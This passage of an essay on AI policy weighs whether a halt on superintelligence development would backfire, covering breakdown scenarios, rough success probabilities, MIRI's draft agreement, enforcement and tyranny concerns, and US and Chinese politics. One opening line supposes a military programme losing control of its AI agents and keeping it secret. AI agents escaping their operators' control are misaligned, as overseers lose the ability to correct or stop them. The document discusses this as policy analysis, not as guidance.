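Suppose the major powers agree to a halt but exempt national security. Military programmes hire the researchers who can no longer work at companies. Unlike OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, a military programme that lost control of its agents would probably keep the incident secret. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep thinking of more efficient methods. After ten years, one country suspects another of cheating, and both start building superintelligence as fast as they can.

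If a halt breaks down, developers resume with far more computing power and better methods than they had when it began, so AI may improve as much in months as it otherwise would have in years. People then have no chance to learn from the systems in between. If the halt has a 0.5 chance of ending this way, and the chance of success is then only 0.1, the halt scores about 0.43 in the original comparison. That is worse than building now, even though a halt that held would have raised the chance of success to 0.8.

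MIRI's draft agreement is meant to prevent most of this. The United States and China would verify each other's compliance, and research would be restricted so that better methods don't accumulate. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving existing chips in place would let a country that openly abandoned the agreement build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and their factories might delay such a country by a decade or more, but everyone would then lose the AI systems they already use.

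Stricter enforcement makes a halt less likely to break but gives more power to those who enforce it. Bostrom fears this could lead towards totalitarian government or make a temporary halt permanent. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This is a reasonable argument for preferring a halt to an uncontrolled race, but a weaker one for preferring it to development paced under public supervision, which would need less surveillance.

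A halt by one country would be the most likely to backfire, because it would not stop developers elsewhere. If b is 1, waiting gives only k × r, which is about 0.38 with the original figures, compared with 0.5 for building now. Supporters of the American and British bills know this and also want each country to work towards an international ban.

A halt would need the US and Chinese governments to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected even Amodei's proposed slowdown, and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Later that month Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have meant AI in general, which he had just decided to rename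 "super intelligence".
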